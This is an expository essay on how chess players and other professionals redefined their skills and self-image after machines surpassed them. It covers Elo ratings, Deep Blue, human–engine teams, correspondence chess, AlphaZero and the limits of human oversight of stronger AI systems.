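# How expert communities changed their self-image after machines surpassed them

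## What it means for a machine to surpass a profession

In several skilled occupations and games, machines now do part or all of the central task better than people who have spent their lives doing it. The oldest case is chess, where IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, in a 1997 match. Machines' lead has widened ever since. Go followed in 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players alive. The methods that had worked for chess failed in Go, a board game about controlling territory. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, work with software that reads some kinds of scan, and many translators now correct machine drafts instead of writing their own. Mathematicians entered a similar situation in 2026.

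Each group had to work out what to say about the machine and then about itself. The answers matter outside these professions too, because lawmakers count on human overseers to keep AI systems in check, and some of those overseers will have to judge work that the system does better than they can.

### Three senses of "surpassed"

In chess and Go, machines are better than people at the whole activity. *When machines take over* (Anicker, 2025), a sociological study of professional chess and its commentary, counts chess among the first complex human activities that machines do better without human help. The best engine (a program that plays or analyses chess or Go) is at least as strong as any grandmaster in every part of the game, including opening play, calculation and long-range planning.

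In radiology, by contrast, a machine may outperform people at one measured task, finding a particular abnormality on a particular kind of image, in a test where the examiners already know the right answers. Radiologists also compare scans with the patient's history and advise the doctors who ordered them. How much a good test result means for the profession depends on how much of the work the test covered and whether its scans resemble those in an ordinary hospital.

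In much of translation, a machine only has to be good enough and cheaper to win the work. A company that needs a manual in nine languages may knowingly choose the worse text because it costs a fraction as much, so a translator can lose the contract even if she is right that her work is better. Computer Weekly, reporting on the International AI Safety Report 2026, a large review of research on AI risks, mentions early evidence that junior positions in fields like writing and translation are most at risk. This evidence is about jobs and doesn't show whether machines translate better than people.

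These differences determine how far people can dispute a machine's superiority. Anicker points out that nobody can deny the engines' lead in chess for long, because ratings track results reliably and any doubter can play an engine. Many occupations have no such test, so their members can keep their authority longer by stressing the machine's weaknesses or redefining the work around human contributions. Sometimes they will also be right, because the complaint that a machine doesn't understand what it is doing has no bearing on the result of a chess game, but in a hospital it may point to real failures that tests of the machine never covered.

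### Elo ratings and the size of the gap

In chess one can put a number on the machine's lead. An Elo rating, which takes its name from the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, is a number for playing strength. The difference between two ratings predicts the expected score, where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If *d* is a player's own rating minus the opponent's, the expected score per game is

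$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score (E) of 0.5. A lead of 100 points raises the higher-rated player's E to 0.64, and a lead of 200 points raises it to 0.76. Every 400 points multiply the odds, E/(1 − E), by ten. After a game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − E). The international chess federation, FIDE (2023), sets the constant K at 10 for players who have reached 2400. A rating therefore changes much more after an upset than after a predictable win.

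Anicker gives Magnus Carlsen's peak rating, the highest any human has achieved, as 2882, and estimates the engine Stockfish's rating in April 2025 at 3642. For Carlsen, *d* = 2882 − 3642 = −760. The exponent −*d*/400 is therefore 1.9, ten to the power of 1.9 is about 79.4, and E = 1/80.4, or roughly 1.2%. Over a hundred games at his best, he could expect a little more than one point, perhaps from two draws and ninety-eight defeats. A strong amateur rated 2122 would do about as well against Carlsen as Carlsen would against Stockfish. Humans have not closed any of this gap by improving. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, puts Kasparov at 2795 when he lost to Deep Blue, only 87 points below Carlsen's record.

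The 1.2% is approximate. FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* presents the formula as a close approximation to the official conversion table, in which the weaker player's expected score rounds to zero once the rating gap exceeds 735 points. The table is based on a normal curve, which has thinner tails than the formula's curve. With the normal curve, Carlsen's expected score is closer to 0.4%.

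A more serious problem is that the two ratings come from separate pools. Carlsen earned his against people, while engine ratings, as ChessBase's *Fritz 21 Handbook* warns, rest purely on games between computers. The formula uses only rating differences, so adding 500 points to every program on an engine list would change no predictions within that list but would make the comparison with Carlsen worthless. The chess server Lichess cautions that ratings from different pools would not be comparable even if everyone used the same rating system.

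An engine's rating also differs from list to list. In *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, Banks (2026) reports figures from a group of engine testers, who rate Stockfish 18 at 4093 points on their list for one variant of chess with shuffled starting positions and at 3829 on their list for another. Ratings also become outdated as new versions are released. Stockfish's developers measured a gain of up to 46 points for version 18 over version 17.

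Enthusiasts have tried to convert ratings between the pools. A contributor to the forum thread *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems* suggests, as a rule of thumb, multiplying the engine rating by 0.70 and adding 840. Stockfish's 3642 then becomes about 3389 on the human scale, the gap shrinks to 507 points, and Carlsen's expected score rises to about 5%. This is weak evidence, and the same contributor calls it useless to extrapolate beyond the range of the available data. Another participant adds that people can adopt strategies aimed at a computer's weaknesses, which ratings based only on games between computers would not reflect. Still, whether the expected score is 0.4% or 5%, the best human loses almost every game.

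### Four responses

People whose work a machine has overtaken tend to respond in four ways.

Denial means rejecting or explaining away evidence that a machine performs the task better. The best-known example is Kasparov's claim in 1997 that a human must have helped Deep Blue, though this was more plausible then than it sounds now. Anicker explains that the programs of that time calculated far more than any person could but judged quiet positions badly, so a hint from a strong player could well have changed the result. The term applies only where there is good evidence that the machine is better, so a radiologist who distrusts a sales brochure is not in denial.

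A profession redefines skill when its members begin to claim that the core of their work is something the machine does not do. Chess masters once regarded their game as partly a science, with rival schools and principles, but commentators now present it mainly as a struggle between two people who can suffer and blunder. Such a redefinition can be an honest discovery about what the work was always for, or a way of saving face. One way to tell which is to check whether the profession trained people in the newly central skill, and paid for it, before the machine arrived.

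A human–AI team is a person and a machine making one decision together. In chess, such a pair is also called a centaur. Kasparov promoted the idea soon after his defeat through advanced chess, in which each player used a computer. The argument for such teams is that they do better than the machine alone. Tournaments and trials can test this, and the result can change as the machine improves.

Deference means accepting the machine's judgement without being able to check it. A player who works out why an engine's move is strong and then adopts it has learned something. A player who memorises the move without knowing why it is strong is deferring, although the two look the same from the outside.

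These responses can coexist in one profession, and even in one room. During the 2013 world championship, the official commentators kept engines out of their broadcast to offer a human view of the games. By then, elite players routinely used engines to prepare, and viewers at home could consult their own. The responses also don't have to come in a fixed order. Kasparov accused the machine's makers and very soon after recommended partnership with machines, while a young player who has never known chess without engines may defer to them from the start.

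### Professional identity and jurisdiction

In sociology, professional identity is the shared answer that members of an occupation give when asked what they are and what makes one of them good. A machine can upset that answer while the occupation flourishes. Anicker finds that chess gained viewers, tournaments and prize money in the same years that its masters stopped being the final authority on what counts as a good move, and that some leading professionals came to see themselves more as "content creators" than as chess players.

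Jurisdiction is a profession's accepted claim to a kind of work, such as doctors' claim to treat illness or lawyers' claim to advise on the law. The term comes from the sociologist Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions*, a 1988 book on the history of expert occupations in England, France and America. A 2019 review, also titled *The system of professions*, summarizes the theory as a contest between professions for the right to handle problems that expertise can solve. When social or technical change weakens one group's claim, another may take over the work, as psychotherapists took over work from the clergy, or the rivals may divide it, as lawyers and accountants did.

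Abbott argues that abstract knowledge protects a profession. A profession can apply its principles to new problems and claim those problems as its own, whereas an occupation that has only a technique cannot move on to new problems when the technique becomes cheap. The review's main example is librarianship. Librarians codified cataloguing, once an esoteric skill, and it passed to clerical staff. Meanwhile, librarians took on new work in schools. On this account, professions redefined their skills to defend themselves against microfilm and rival occupations long before AI.

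The reviewer notes that Abbott's theory can show where a fight over jurisdiction will break out but not who will win, because Abbott gives no weights to the many factors involved. The theory is also awkward to apply to machines. A profession's rivals are the people who deploy a program, such as a hospital, translation agency or software company, because the program itself has no professional association and makes no claim to jurisdiction. Losing a task to a machine is therefore different from losing jurisdiction. A radiologist can keep legal responsibility for a report after software has done most of the image analysis, and a translator can still produce the better text after a client has stopped believing that translators are needed.

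### From expert to overseer

Oversight means that a person monitors an AI system and can correct, reject or stop what it does. The EU's AI Act already requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them (the current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page). INNOQ's *Article 14*, a plain-language summary, divides oversight into monitoring, intervening, understanding and overriding. Overseers override a system when they replace its answer with their own, which can fix a wrong answer or spoil a correct one.

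Understanding is the hardest of these to require of someone less capable than the machine. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes defining when oversight is effective, or when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough, as an unsolved problem.

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong, makes the overseer's position worse. Researchers documented it in aviation long before today's AI systems, and the AI Act mentions it by name. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act mostly relies on providers to make overseers aware of the bias, although its causes also lie in the system's design and the setting where people use it. Awareness does little to help overseers who have only forty seconds to check each case.

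Deskilling is a person's loss of unaided ability after relying on a machine. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* cites a finding that clinicians' rate of detecting tumours during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, was 6% lower after several months of working with AI assistance. This before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients. If the effect is real, it is a problem for any plan that relies on humans as the backup, because using the machine makes them less able to take over from it.

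Some professionals have already spent years beside machines that outdid them, and their experience offers evidence about what it means for a machine to surpass a profession. Stafford treats chess as a preview because superhuman intelligence has existed in the game for decades. Anicker more cautiously calls chess a "model case", one that lets people observe machine superiority rather than speculate about it but isn't typical of other fields. Chess has fixed rules, a clear score and low stakes, and people value human play for its own sake.

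The larger gap in the evidence is that none of these groups has to oversee machines that completely surpass it, as overseers of more capable AI would. Chess and Go engines are far better than human players, but the players are not responsible for catching the engines' errors. Radiologists and translators are responsible for catching a machine's errors, but in many cases they can still correct it from their own knowledge.

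## Chess from Kasparov's defeat to human–computer teams, 1997–2017

Well into the 1990s, strong chess players had reason to expect to stay ahead of computers, which were still weak in quiet positions. In *Can Chess Survive Artificial Intelligence?*, Wilkenfeld quotes Kasparov's later verdict that even the dangerous programs of the early 1990s played "ugly and inhuman" chess. Masters also know much that they cannot put into words or code. Anicker quotes a commentator who couldn't explain what was wrong with certain weak squares and could say only that they were ugly to look at. Critics of AI such as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had long argued that programs made of explicit rules would lack this kind of knowledge.

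Other people expected machines to win eventually, but only once they had general intelligence. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Douglas Hofstadter guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that a program able to beat anyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might get bored with the game. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had already written in 1950 that a good chess program would force people either to admit that machines can think or to narrow what they meant by thinking.

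In 1988 journalists asked Kasparov whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000. He said no, and offered to advise any grandmaster who had difficulty playing computers. Later that year Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen. The program ChessGenius beat Kasparov himself in a fast game in 1994, and Deep Blue beat him in one game at full tournament speed in 1996, although he won that match 4–2.

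### How Deep Blue chose its moves

Deep Blue searched a tree of possible continuations. From the current position it generated the legal moves, then the replies to each, then the replies to those, and gave every position at the edge of the tree a score. Then it worked backwards. If *V*(*p*) is the value of position *p* for the player whose turn it is, and *p*ₘ is the position after move *m*, then

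$$V(p) = \max_{m}\,[-V(p_m)]$$

The minus sign is there because a position that is good for one player is equally bad for the other. The program picked the move that left its opponent with the least valuable position.

A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so a search six turns deep (three by each side) covers about 35⁶, or 1.8 billion, positions. Deep Blue had hundreds of purpose-built chips and could examine up to 200 million positions a second, so this search would take it about nine seconds. Searching two turns deeper would take about three hours. Chess programs therefore drop a line once it is clear that one of the players has a better option elsewhere, and they follow captures and checks further than quiet moves.

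Deep Blue scored the positions at the end of its search with an evaluation function, a formula that adds up things like material, pawn structure and king safety. Real Life's *Computer Moves*, an essay written twenty years after the match, points out how many grandmasters helped IBM's engineers tune it. Much of the function was human knowledge that Deep Blue's makers had written into it in advance.

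### Game two and the accusation

Kasparov won the first of the six games in New York in May 1997. In the second, Deep Blue could have sent its queen into his position and won pawns. Programs of the period usually took material when they could, but Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns and put a bishop in the centre, which shut down the counterattack Kasparov was hoping for. He resigned a few moves later. Analysts soon found that he could probably have forced a draw by checking the white king endlessly. He had evidently assumed that a machine that calculated so well would not leave him such an escape, yet the same game convinced him that Deep Blue could not be playing alone.

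Without accusing IBM outright, Kasparov compared the machine's play to Diego Maradona's "Hand of God" goal at the 1986 World Cup, which Maradona had punched into the net. He asked for printouts of the machine's calculations. According to Real Life, IBM refused and published the logs only later. The next three games were draws. On 11 May Kasparov lost the final game in 19 moves, and the match 3½–2½.

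Real Life also repeats a story that the suspicious move was random and caused by a bug in the program. The story seems to confuse two games. The move that Deep Blue's engineers traced to a bug came at the end of game one, which Kasparov won.

In *Deep Thinking* (2017), his book about the matches, Kasparov withdrew his accusation that IBM had cheated. For years he had said he didn't know whether it had. Now he said it hadn't, though he still thought it had behaved badly. He had gone over the games with modern engines and found that Deep Blue had played worse than he remembered, and that he himself had played much worse.

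Kasparov's doubt that Deep Blue was the stronger player was more reasonable than people usually assume. By the Elo formula, its 3½–2½ win corresponds to a lead of about 58 points, and six games are far too few to establish a lead that small. As late as 2003, Kasparov drew a four-game match with X3D Fritz, a program running on four commercially available processors. He was also right that Deep Blue's play reflected human judgement, but grandmasters had supplied it before the match.

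### Whether chess had ever needed intelligence

Another response was to accept the result but deny that it mattered. The linguist Noam Chomsky, quoted in Real Life, found a computer's victory no more interesting than a bulldozer's ability to lift more than an athlete. Kasparov later said, according to Silberzahn in *Artificial Intelligence*, that he had lost to a sophisticated alarm clock. Both remarks take the second option Shannon had laid out in 1950, because they reserve thinking for humans by no longer counting chess as thinking.

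John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had once called chess the fruit fly of his field, a simple organism on which to study something general. By 1989 he had concluded that the programs' progress revealed nothing about human intelligence. The best humans were still winning then, so he was not changing his standard after a defeat. He later complained that computer chess had developed as if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies for races. His complaint was about what researchers learned from chess programs, and he didn't claim that people need no intelligence to play the game.

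Chomsky's comparison is weaker because a bulldozer contains no weightlifter's knowledge, whereas Deep Blue's search would have been useless without an evaluation function that grandmasters had helped to write. The comparison also gave little comfort to people who had built their lives around chess. Real Life quotes an anonymous player, once promising in their country, who gave up the game after the match because its beauty seemed to be over.

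### From León to the 2005 freestyle tournament

Kasparov's more lasting response was advanced chess, which combined human and machine strength. He and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov played the first such match in León, Spain, in June 1998 and drew 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in a series of fast games without computers. He concluded that the engines had cancelled his advantage in calculation. Ten games between the same two people are weak evidence for that, though later data also support it.

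In 2005 an online freestyle chess tournament admitted any combination of people and machines, and several grandmasters entered with strong engines. The winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two American amateurs with national ratings below 1700, who used three ordinary computers. They could not have judged most grandmaster moves on their own. Their skill lay in running several engines side by side, noticing where the programs recommended different moves, and making them search those lines more deeply.

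Kasparov concluded from the result that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably in his view, to a strong human with a machine and an inferior process. *AI in Chess* (2026), an online compilation, reproduces this formula, and management writers have repeated it ever since. It rests on one tournament, however, and the reasoning is somewhat circular because Kasparov identified the better process by looking at who had won. To test the idea, one would have to measure a team's skill in some events and see whether it predicted the team's results in others.

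### What predicted success with an engine

Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, came close to doing this. They identified the people who had entered the official tournaments for centaurs and for engines, and collected their ordinary games from 2000 to 2017. The sample has 112 players from 39 national federations in 3,281 tournaments. The players' average Elo rating was a little above 1800, while their engines averaged 3155. In the engine tournaments the programs played unaided, but people chose and tuned them beforehand.

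In ordinary chess, a player whose rating was one standard deviation (183 points) higher was about 22 percentage points more likely to win and 16 percentage points less likely to lose. In centaur games, where humans teamed up with engines, the effect of the player's rating on winning disappeared, and its effect on losing was negligible. The engine's rating didn't predict results either, probably because everyone could download nearly the same programs.

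A player's record in earlier engine-assisted events predicted results. Players with a record one standard deviation better were 7.6 percentage points more likely to win centaur games and 8.4 points less likely to lose engine games. This skill had no detectable connection with ordinary chess ability in centaur play, and in engine play the relation was, if anything, negative (p = 0.06, from only 84 observations). These findings give some support to Kasparov's view that handling the machine was a separate talent.

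It is harder to say how strong this support is, because the main analysis covers 905 centaur games but only 122 engine games. A good record may also partly reflect a faster computer, which would carry over from one event to the next just as talent would. Players also chose which events to enter, and the average rating in centaur events fell from 2462 in 2005 to 1928 in 2014. Krakowski and colleagues checked the early years separately and found the same pattern, which makes self-selection a less likely explanation.

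The study also included no games between centaur teams and engines playing alone, so it does not show whether the person improved on the machine. Draws made up 39% of ordinary games, 54% of centaur games and 77% of engine games. Centaur games may have been drawn less often than engine games because people contributed winning ideas or because they made mistakes.

### When human input stopped helping

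As a chess engine improves, a human partner can become a burden to it without getting any worse. In an invented example, an engine errs on 50 of every 1,000 moves, and its partner corrects 40% of the errors but spoils 1% of the good moves. The partner repairs 20 moves and ruins about 10, so the team gains. If the engine improves until it errs on only 5 moves in 1,000, the same partner repairs 2 and still ruins about 10. In general, overriding the engine helps only while it errs often enough for the partner's corrections to outweigh the partner's own mistakes.

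Nobody recorded the moment when human help stopped improving a computer's chess. In 2005 human–computer teams clearly had the advantage. In 2014 the technology writer Kevin Kelly reported that teams had won 53 games and unaided engines 42 at a freestyle event that year. These figures mean little without the number of games each side played, but they don't suggest that the humans were useless. Anicker writes that by 2017 human intervention could only make computers play worse. A former challenger for the world title, speaking in 2024, placed the change within about the same decade. He said that ten years earlier, with a laptop and his own knowledge, he would have faced a supercomputer without fear, but that he was no longer sure a supercomputer would gain anything from his help.

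Some people kept believing in the teams after the evidence no longer supported them. Real Life claimed around 2017 that a human with a computer could still easily beat a computer alone, and Wilkenfeld repeated the claim in 2019, but neither gives results to support it. By then DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, had shown that a program could also excel at the long-term judgement people had been supplying.

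The sceptics' evidence is also limited, since it consists mainly of the opinions of very strong players, who know the engines well but have not published a controlled comparison. Their view is still more credible for play at ordinary tournament speeds, because pride would have inclined them to say the opposite.

### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess, in which players send their moves by post or server and take days over each one, provides the best record of what people add to an engine's play when they have plenty of time. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines, so every serious competitor plays as part of a human–AI team. The Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA) lists the results of the world championship finals.

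| Final | Years | Games | Draws | Draw rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 85 | 22 | 25.9% |
| 13th | 1989–1998 | 136 | 66 | 48.5% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 136 | 74 | 54.4% |
| 24th | 2009–2012 | 136 | 101 | 74.3% |
| 27th | 2011–2014 | 136 | 120 | 88.2% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 136 | 127 | 93.4% |
| 31st | 2019–2022 | 136 | 121 | 89.0% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 136 | 119 | 87.5% |

The small decline in the draw rate at the end is misleading because one competitor lost 13 of the 17 decisive games in the 32nd final, according to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*. Without his games, 116 of the remaining 120 were draws, or 97%. Champions have also needed fewer wins over time. The winner of the 24th final won six of his 16 games, according to ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final*, and the winner of the 29th won three, according to ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final*. Jon Edwards, an American, won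 the 32nd final with two wins, after a tiebreak with three players who had the same score.

In the 33rd world championship final of correspondence chess, the first 55 games to finish were all draws. Uski (2023), in the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, attributed this to 17 copies of Stockfish playing one another. Nine wins were then recorded within a month. Another participant explained that the three-time champion Aleksandr Dronov had died and his opponents were being awarded the points. When the event ended in 2025, ten players shared the title.

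Draws were already becoming more common before engines mattered, because good players make fewer mistakes. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) notes that 75% of the games in the 1886 world championship match had a winner, compared with less than 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches. A draw rate of 97% doesn't prove that the people contribute nothing, because if best play leads to a draw, two excellent teams will draw whoever found the moves. But it does limit how many points human skill can be worth. If some finalists still add more than others, the difference almost never decides a game.

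### The case that people still add something

Edwards rejects the idea that his opponents simply copy Stockfish. His best evidence is a game he began in 2017 against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. Edwards (2023) says in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* that he prepared a bishop move for the twelfth turn that engines had always rejected, because it seems to lose a knight a few moves later. But White can then sacrifice the bishop and win by force. Edwards had written a book about that type of sacrifice. The engines still rejected the move after days of analysis, but when he entered the sacrifice himself and ran the search from there, they confirmed that it worked. Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, reached the same position soon afterwards and played a different move.

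Engines prune their search so that they can look deeper, but pruning can discard a line that looks lost early on. A human expert who suspects the line is not lost can make a real contribution by putting it back. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* also describes opening research as joint work between humans and engines, though the article promotes a database of correspondence games.

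The Lobanov game is weak evidence about teams in general. Edwards chose it because he won, and there is no matching list of hunches that failed or lost the game. Edwards also gives a reason to credit the hardware when he blames the Russian team's poor result in a correspondence Olympiad on sanctions that cut its players off from powerful computers. He challenges anyone who thinks a laptop running Stockfish could draw with the champions to prove it. A fair test would be to enter an unaided engine in a final on hardware as good as everyone else's, but neither he nor the forum's sceptics cite such a test.

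His other article on the subject, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, is gloomier. He places the Lobanov game in a period that ended when engines adopted neural networks, and he admits that one of his two wins in the final came from a clerical error. He thinks the main hope left to humans is slow manoeuvring behind fixed pawns, where a plan can extend further ahead than the engine can calculate. He tried this in the final against Sergey Osipov. By his count, he needed 37 moves to get Black to push one pawn one square. The next step would have taken more than fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a player to claim a draw at fifty. He switched to another plan, and the game was drawn.

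ICCF has been looking for ways to bring back decisive games. In *ICCF tries to value draws*, another thread that Uski started, a participant describes a new high-level event with imposed openings, a method borrowed from engine tournaments. A return to unaided play has less support. ICCF's *Report of the Rules Director* records that in 2025 its rules committee discussed a separate division without engines, but the idea failed to win a majority.

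## Chess since neural networks: engines as judges of human play

In 2017 strong chess players could still claim to judge quiet positions better than machines, because Stockfish, then the leading engine, relied on a hand-written evaluation function, much as Deep Blue had. That December DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a chess program with no hand-written evaluation function.

### How AlphaZero learned

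In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave the program only the rules of the game and a neural network, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers that start out random. For any position, the network produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the game's result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

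AlphaZero then plays against itself. Before each move it explores a tree of continuations, guided by the network's probabilities and values, and the number of times it visits each move gives a second set of probabilities, *πₐ*. These are usually better than the network's first guess because they include some looking ahead. When the game ends with result *z* (−1, 0 or +1), training adjusts the network's numbers, θ, to reduce the loss

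$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is large when the network predicted the result badly, and the second is large when its move probabilities differ from those of the search. The last term keeps the numbers in θ small. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating games. The fully trained program then played Stockfish a hundred times, winning 28 games and drawing 72. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its advantage had to come from evaluating positions better and choosing better ones to examine, abilities that grandmasters had regarded as their own.

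The two programs ran on different hardware at a fixed minute per move, so the score does not measure the gap between them precisely. But in 2019 Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built outside DeepMind on the same method, also outperformed the best engine of the older kind, as Anicker recounts. Stockfish adopted a neural network in 2020 and took back first place. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) puts the gain in strength from the new engines at less than 30 Elo points, which is tiny compared with the 700 or so that already separated engines from people. The new engines mattered to players' self-image mainly because they were strong in the one area where people had still felt needed.

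Much of what masters had believed about chess turned out to be right. AlphaZero independently discovered each of the twelve openings that people play most. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that many human chess concepts could be read from the network's internal activity, although it had never seen a human game. Some of the masters' beliefs did not hold up. They had generally considered early pawn advances at the edge of the board slow and weakening, but AlphaZero and Leela used them to restrict their opponents, and grandmasters soon copied the idea. A top-20 player whom Anicker cites said in 2023 that people can no longer correct engines. They can reject a line as too complicated for them to play, but they can't improve the analysis.

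### What 271 hours of commentary contain

Anicker studied this loss of authority through the way people talk about chess during live broadcasts. He collected transcripts from five world championships and six of the candidates tournaments that select the challenger, all held between 2013 and 2024. The transcripts cover about 271 hours and contain about 2.2 million words. For most events he picked four or five videos at random. He then used software to list the words grammatically linked to terms like "engine", "computer" and "human", and read the passages that seemed important.

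In 2013, when the commentators worked without engines, any viewer with a computer could refute their assessments at once. Showing the engine's best move would have prevented this, but the broadcast would then have been about whether the players found it. At the 2014 world championship, organisers settled on a compromise, an evaluation bar beside the board that shows how strongly the engine favours White or Black but not its preferred move. Commentators still explain the game in human terms, but they usually start from the bar and withdraw an opinion when the bar moves against it.

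The engine also supplies the players' marks. Anicker describes "accuracy", a concept that he says chess did not have until recently, as the degree to which a player's moves agree with the engine's. The usual calculation is a little more forgiving than that, because a player loses nothing for choosing a different move that is just as good. In the version that Lichess publishes, *c* is the engine's evaluation in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The formula first turns *c* into a winning chance *W*, and then turns the drop in *W* caused by a move, Δ*W*, into an accuracy score *A*:

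$$W = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-0.00368\,c}}, \qquad A = 103.17\,e^{-0.0435\,\Delta W} - 3.17$$

In a level position, a move that lowers the engine's evaluation by two pawns reduces *W* from 50 to about 32 and scores 45%. If the player's lead falls from ten pawns to eight, *W* drops only from 97.5 to 95, and the move scores 89%. The score for a game combines the scores of its moves. Because every number comes from the engine, a new version can change the score of a game played a century ago.

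Commentators tend to qualify their praise for moves the engine rates poorly. Anicker counted 24 cases in which they called something good "practically speaking" and five in which it was good "from a human point of view", while "the engine says" or "the computer says" appears 158 times. These totals cover the whole collection, so they don't show whether the habit grew, and 24 is a small number in 2.2 million words. Transcripts from 2016 and 2017, just before AlphaZero's arrival, are missing. The change from banning engines to showing the evaluation bar is better evidence, because it altered every broadcast and anyone can check it.

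Professionals have the same problem when they prepare for games, and they complain about it themselves. They memorise long sequences of engine moves, and one commentator at the 2024 world championship described a terrible "disconnect" between that preparation and a player's own understanding, because "your assistant, the computer, is far, far too strong for you". The German grandmaster Jan Gustafsson, quoted by the technology site TechSpot, calls uncritical deference to the engine "hitting spacebar", after the key that plays its top choice. This works until the opponent leaves the memorised line, and then the player can lose without knowing why.

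### What players and audiences value instead

If the engine decides which moves are right, human chess has to offer something other than correct play. Anicker describes how broadcasters have built on the appeal of a struggle between two fallible people. Some tournaments show the players' heart rates or provide a "confessional booth" where a player can talk to the audience during the game. The evaluation bar adds to the drama because it shows viewers that a move is a blunder before the player who made it realizes.

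Live streaming has also created new kinds of career. Some popular commentators are not especially strong players and rely on engines for chess analysis, but are skilled at telling the story of a game. One of the world's best players said at the 2024 Candidates Tournament that he would not play at all if he couldn't make videos about his games.

Players have also changed the format of the game, partly to escape the engine's influence. The twelve slow games of the 2018 world championship between Magnus Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana took more than fifty hours and were all drawn. Carlsen kept his title by winning faster games. He defended it once more, in 2021, and then gave it up. TechSpot attributes his decision to a lack of motivation, while Anicker points out that FIDE had refused his demand for more games and faster ones. With less time to think, players make more mistakes and benefit less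 from what they have memorised.

Carlsen has also promoted Fischer Random chess, which the former world champion Bobby Fischer introduced. It shuffles the back-row pieces before each game, which makes memorised openings almost useless. Its organisers now call it freestyle chess, but it is unrelated to the freestyle tournaments of 2005, which let people consult engines. Carlsen still plays slow chess, and won the Norway Chess tournament in 2025. According to TechSpot, he now holds titles in all three main formats.

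Younger grandmasters deliberately choose moves that engines rank second or third, because opponents who also use engines are less likely to have studied them. At the 2024 Candidates Tournament, Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu, then 18, answered a very old opening with a move that engines had long rated inferior. Peter Leko, a former challenger for the world title who was commentating, said he hadn't seen it in 25 years. Praggnanandhaa's opponent had to think for himself and lost. The chess writer Peter Doggers explains that players used to look for a clear advantage in the opening but now look for surprises that the computer rates as equal. They therefore still rely on engines to check that a surprise is safe.

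This redefinition of skill seems at least partly honest, and not just a way of saving face, because chess already had the purpose it describes. Organisers paid players for beating other people long before engines existed, and nerves and surprise always helped them do it. The heart-rate monitors and confessional booths are newer, and have more to do with selling chess to people who can't follow the moves. The masters' real loss was their claim to find out the truth about the game, which some of them had cared about as much as winning.

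### Whether people play better chess

Engines allow researchers to measure the quality of moves made long before engines existed. *Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run* (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020) does this for professional chess. Its data cover more than 1.6 million moves from over 24,000 games between 1890 and 2014, according to a summary on Scimex, a science news site. The quality of play rose throughout the period. Players also reached a given level at younger ages, and this shift followed their year of birth rather than the calendar year, so it did not come from everyone improving at once. According to Stafford's description of the paper's chart, the share of moves that match the engine's choice rises faster for players born after about 1980, who could train with strong programs at home while still learning.

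Bilalić and colleagues looked for sudden improvements in a more recent period. They analysed 11.6 million moves from games played between 1985 and 2021. About half the moves were by each year's twenty highest-rated players, twenty best players under 20 and twenty best over 65, and the rest were by their opponents. The researchers compared moves 11 to 60 of each game with the choices of Stockfish 16.

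The best players improved slowly, with no clear jump. Their accuracy correlated with the rating of the strongest available engine (0.75), but this is weak evidence that engines caused the improvement, because any two things that rise over the same decades will correlate. The juniors improved suddenly in about 1999, when home computers had become powerful and the internet had made game collections easy to get. That fits the idea that engines help most while a player is still learning, though the data can't separate the effect of engines from that of the internet.

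Estimates of how much the elite gained differ a lot. Bilalić and colleagues find that the top twenty chose the engine's preferred move only about 2% more often in 2010 than in 1995, while Strittmatter and colleagues' figure is over 8%, possibly because their older study looked at a narrower group, world champions and their opponents. Memory may also account for part of the gain in both studies. Professionals now know some lines to move 18 or 20, so leaving out the first ten moves does not remove all of their preparation, and a move memorised from an engine looks the same in the data as one the player worked out.

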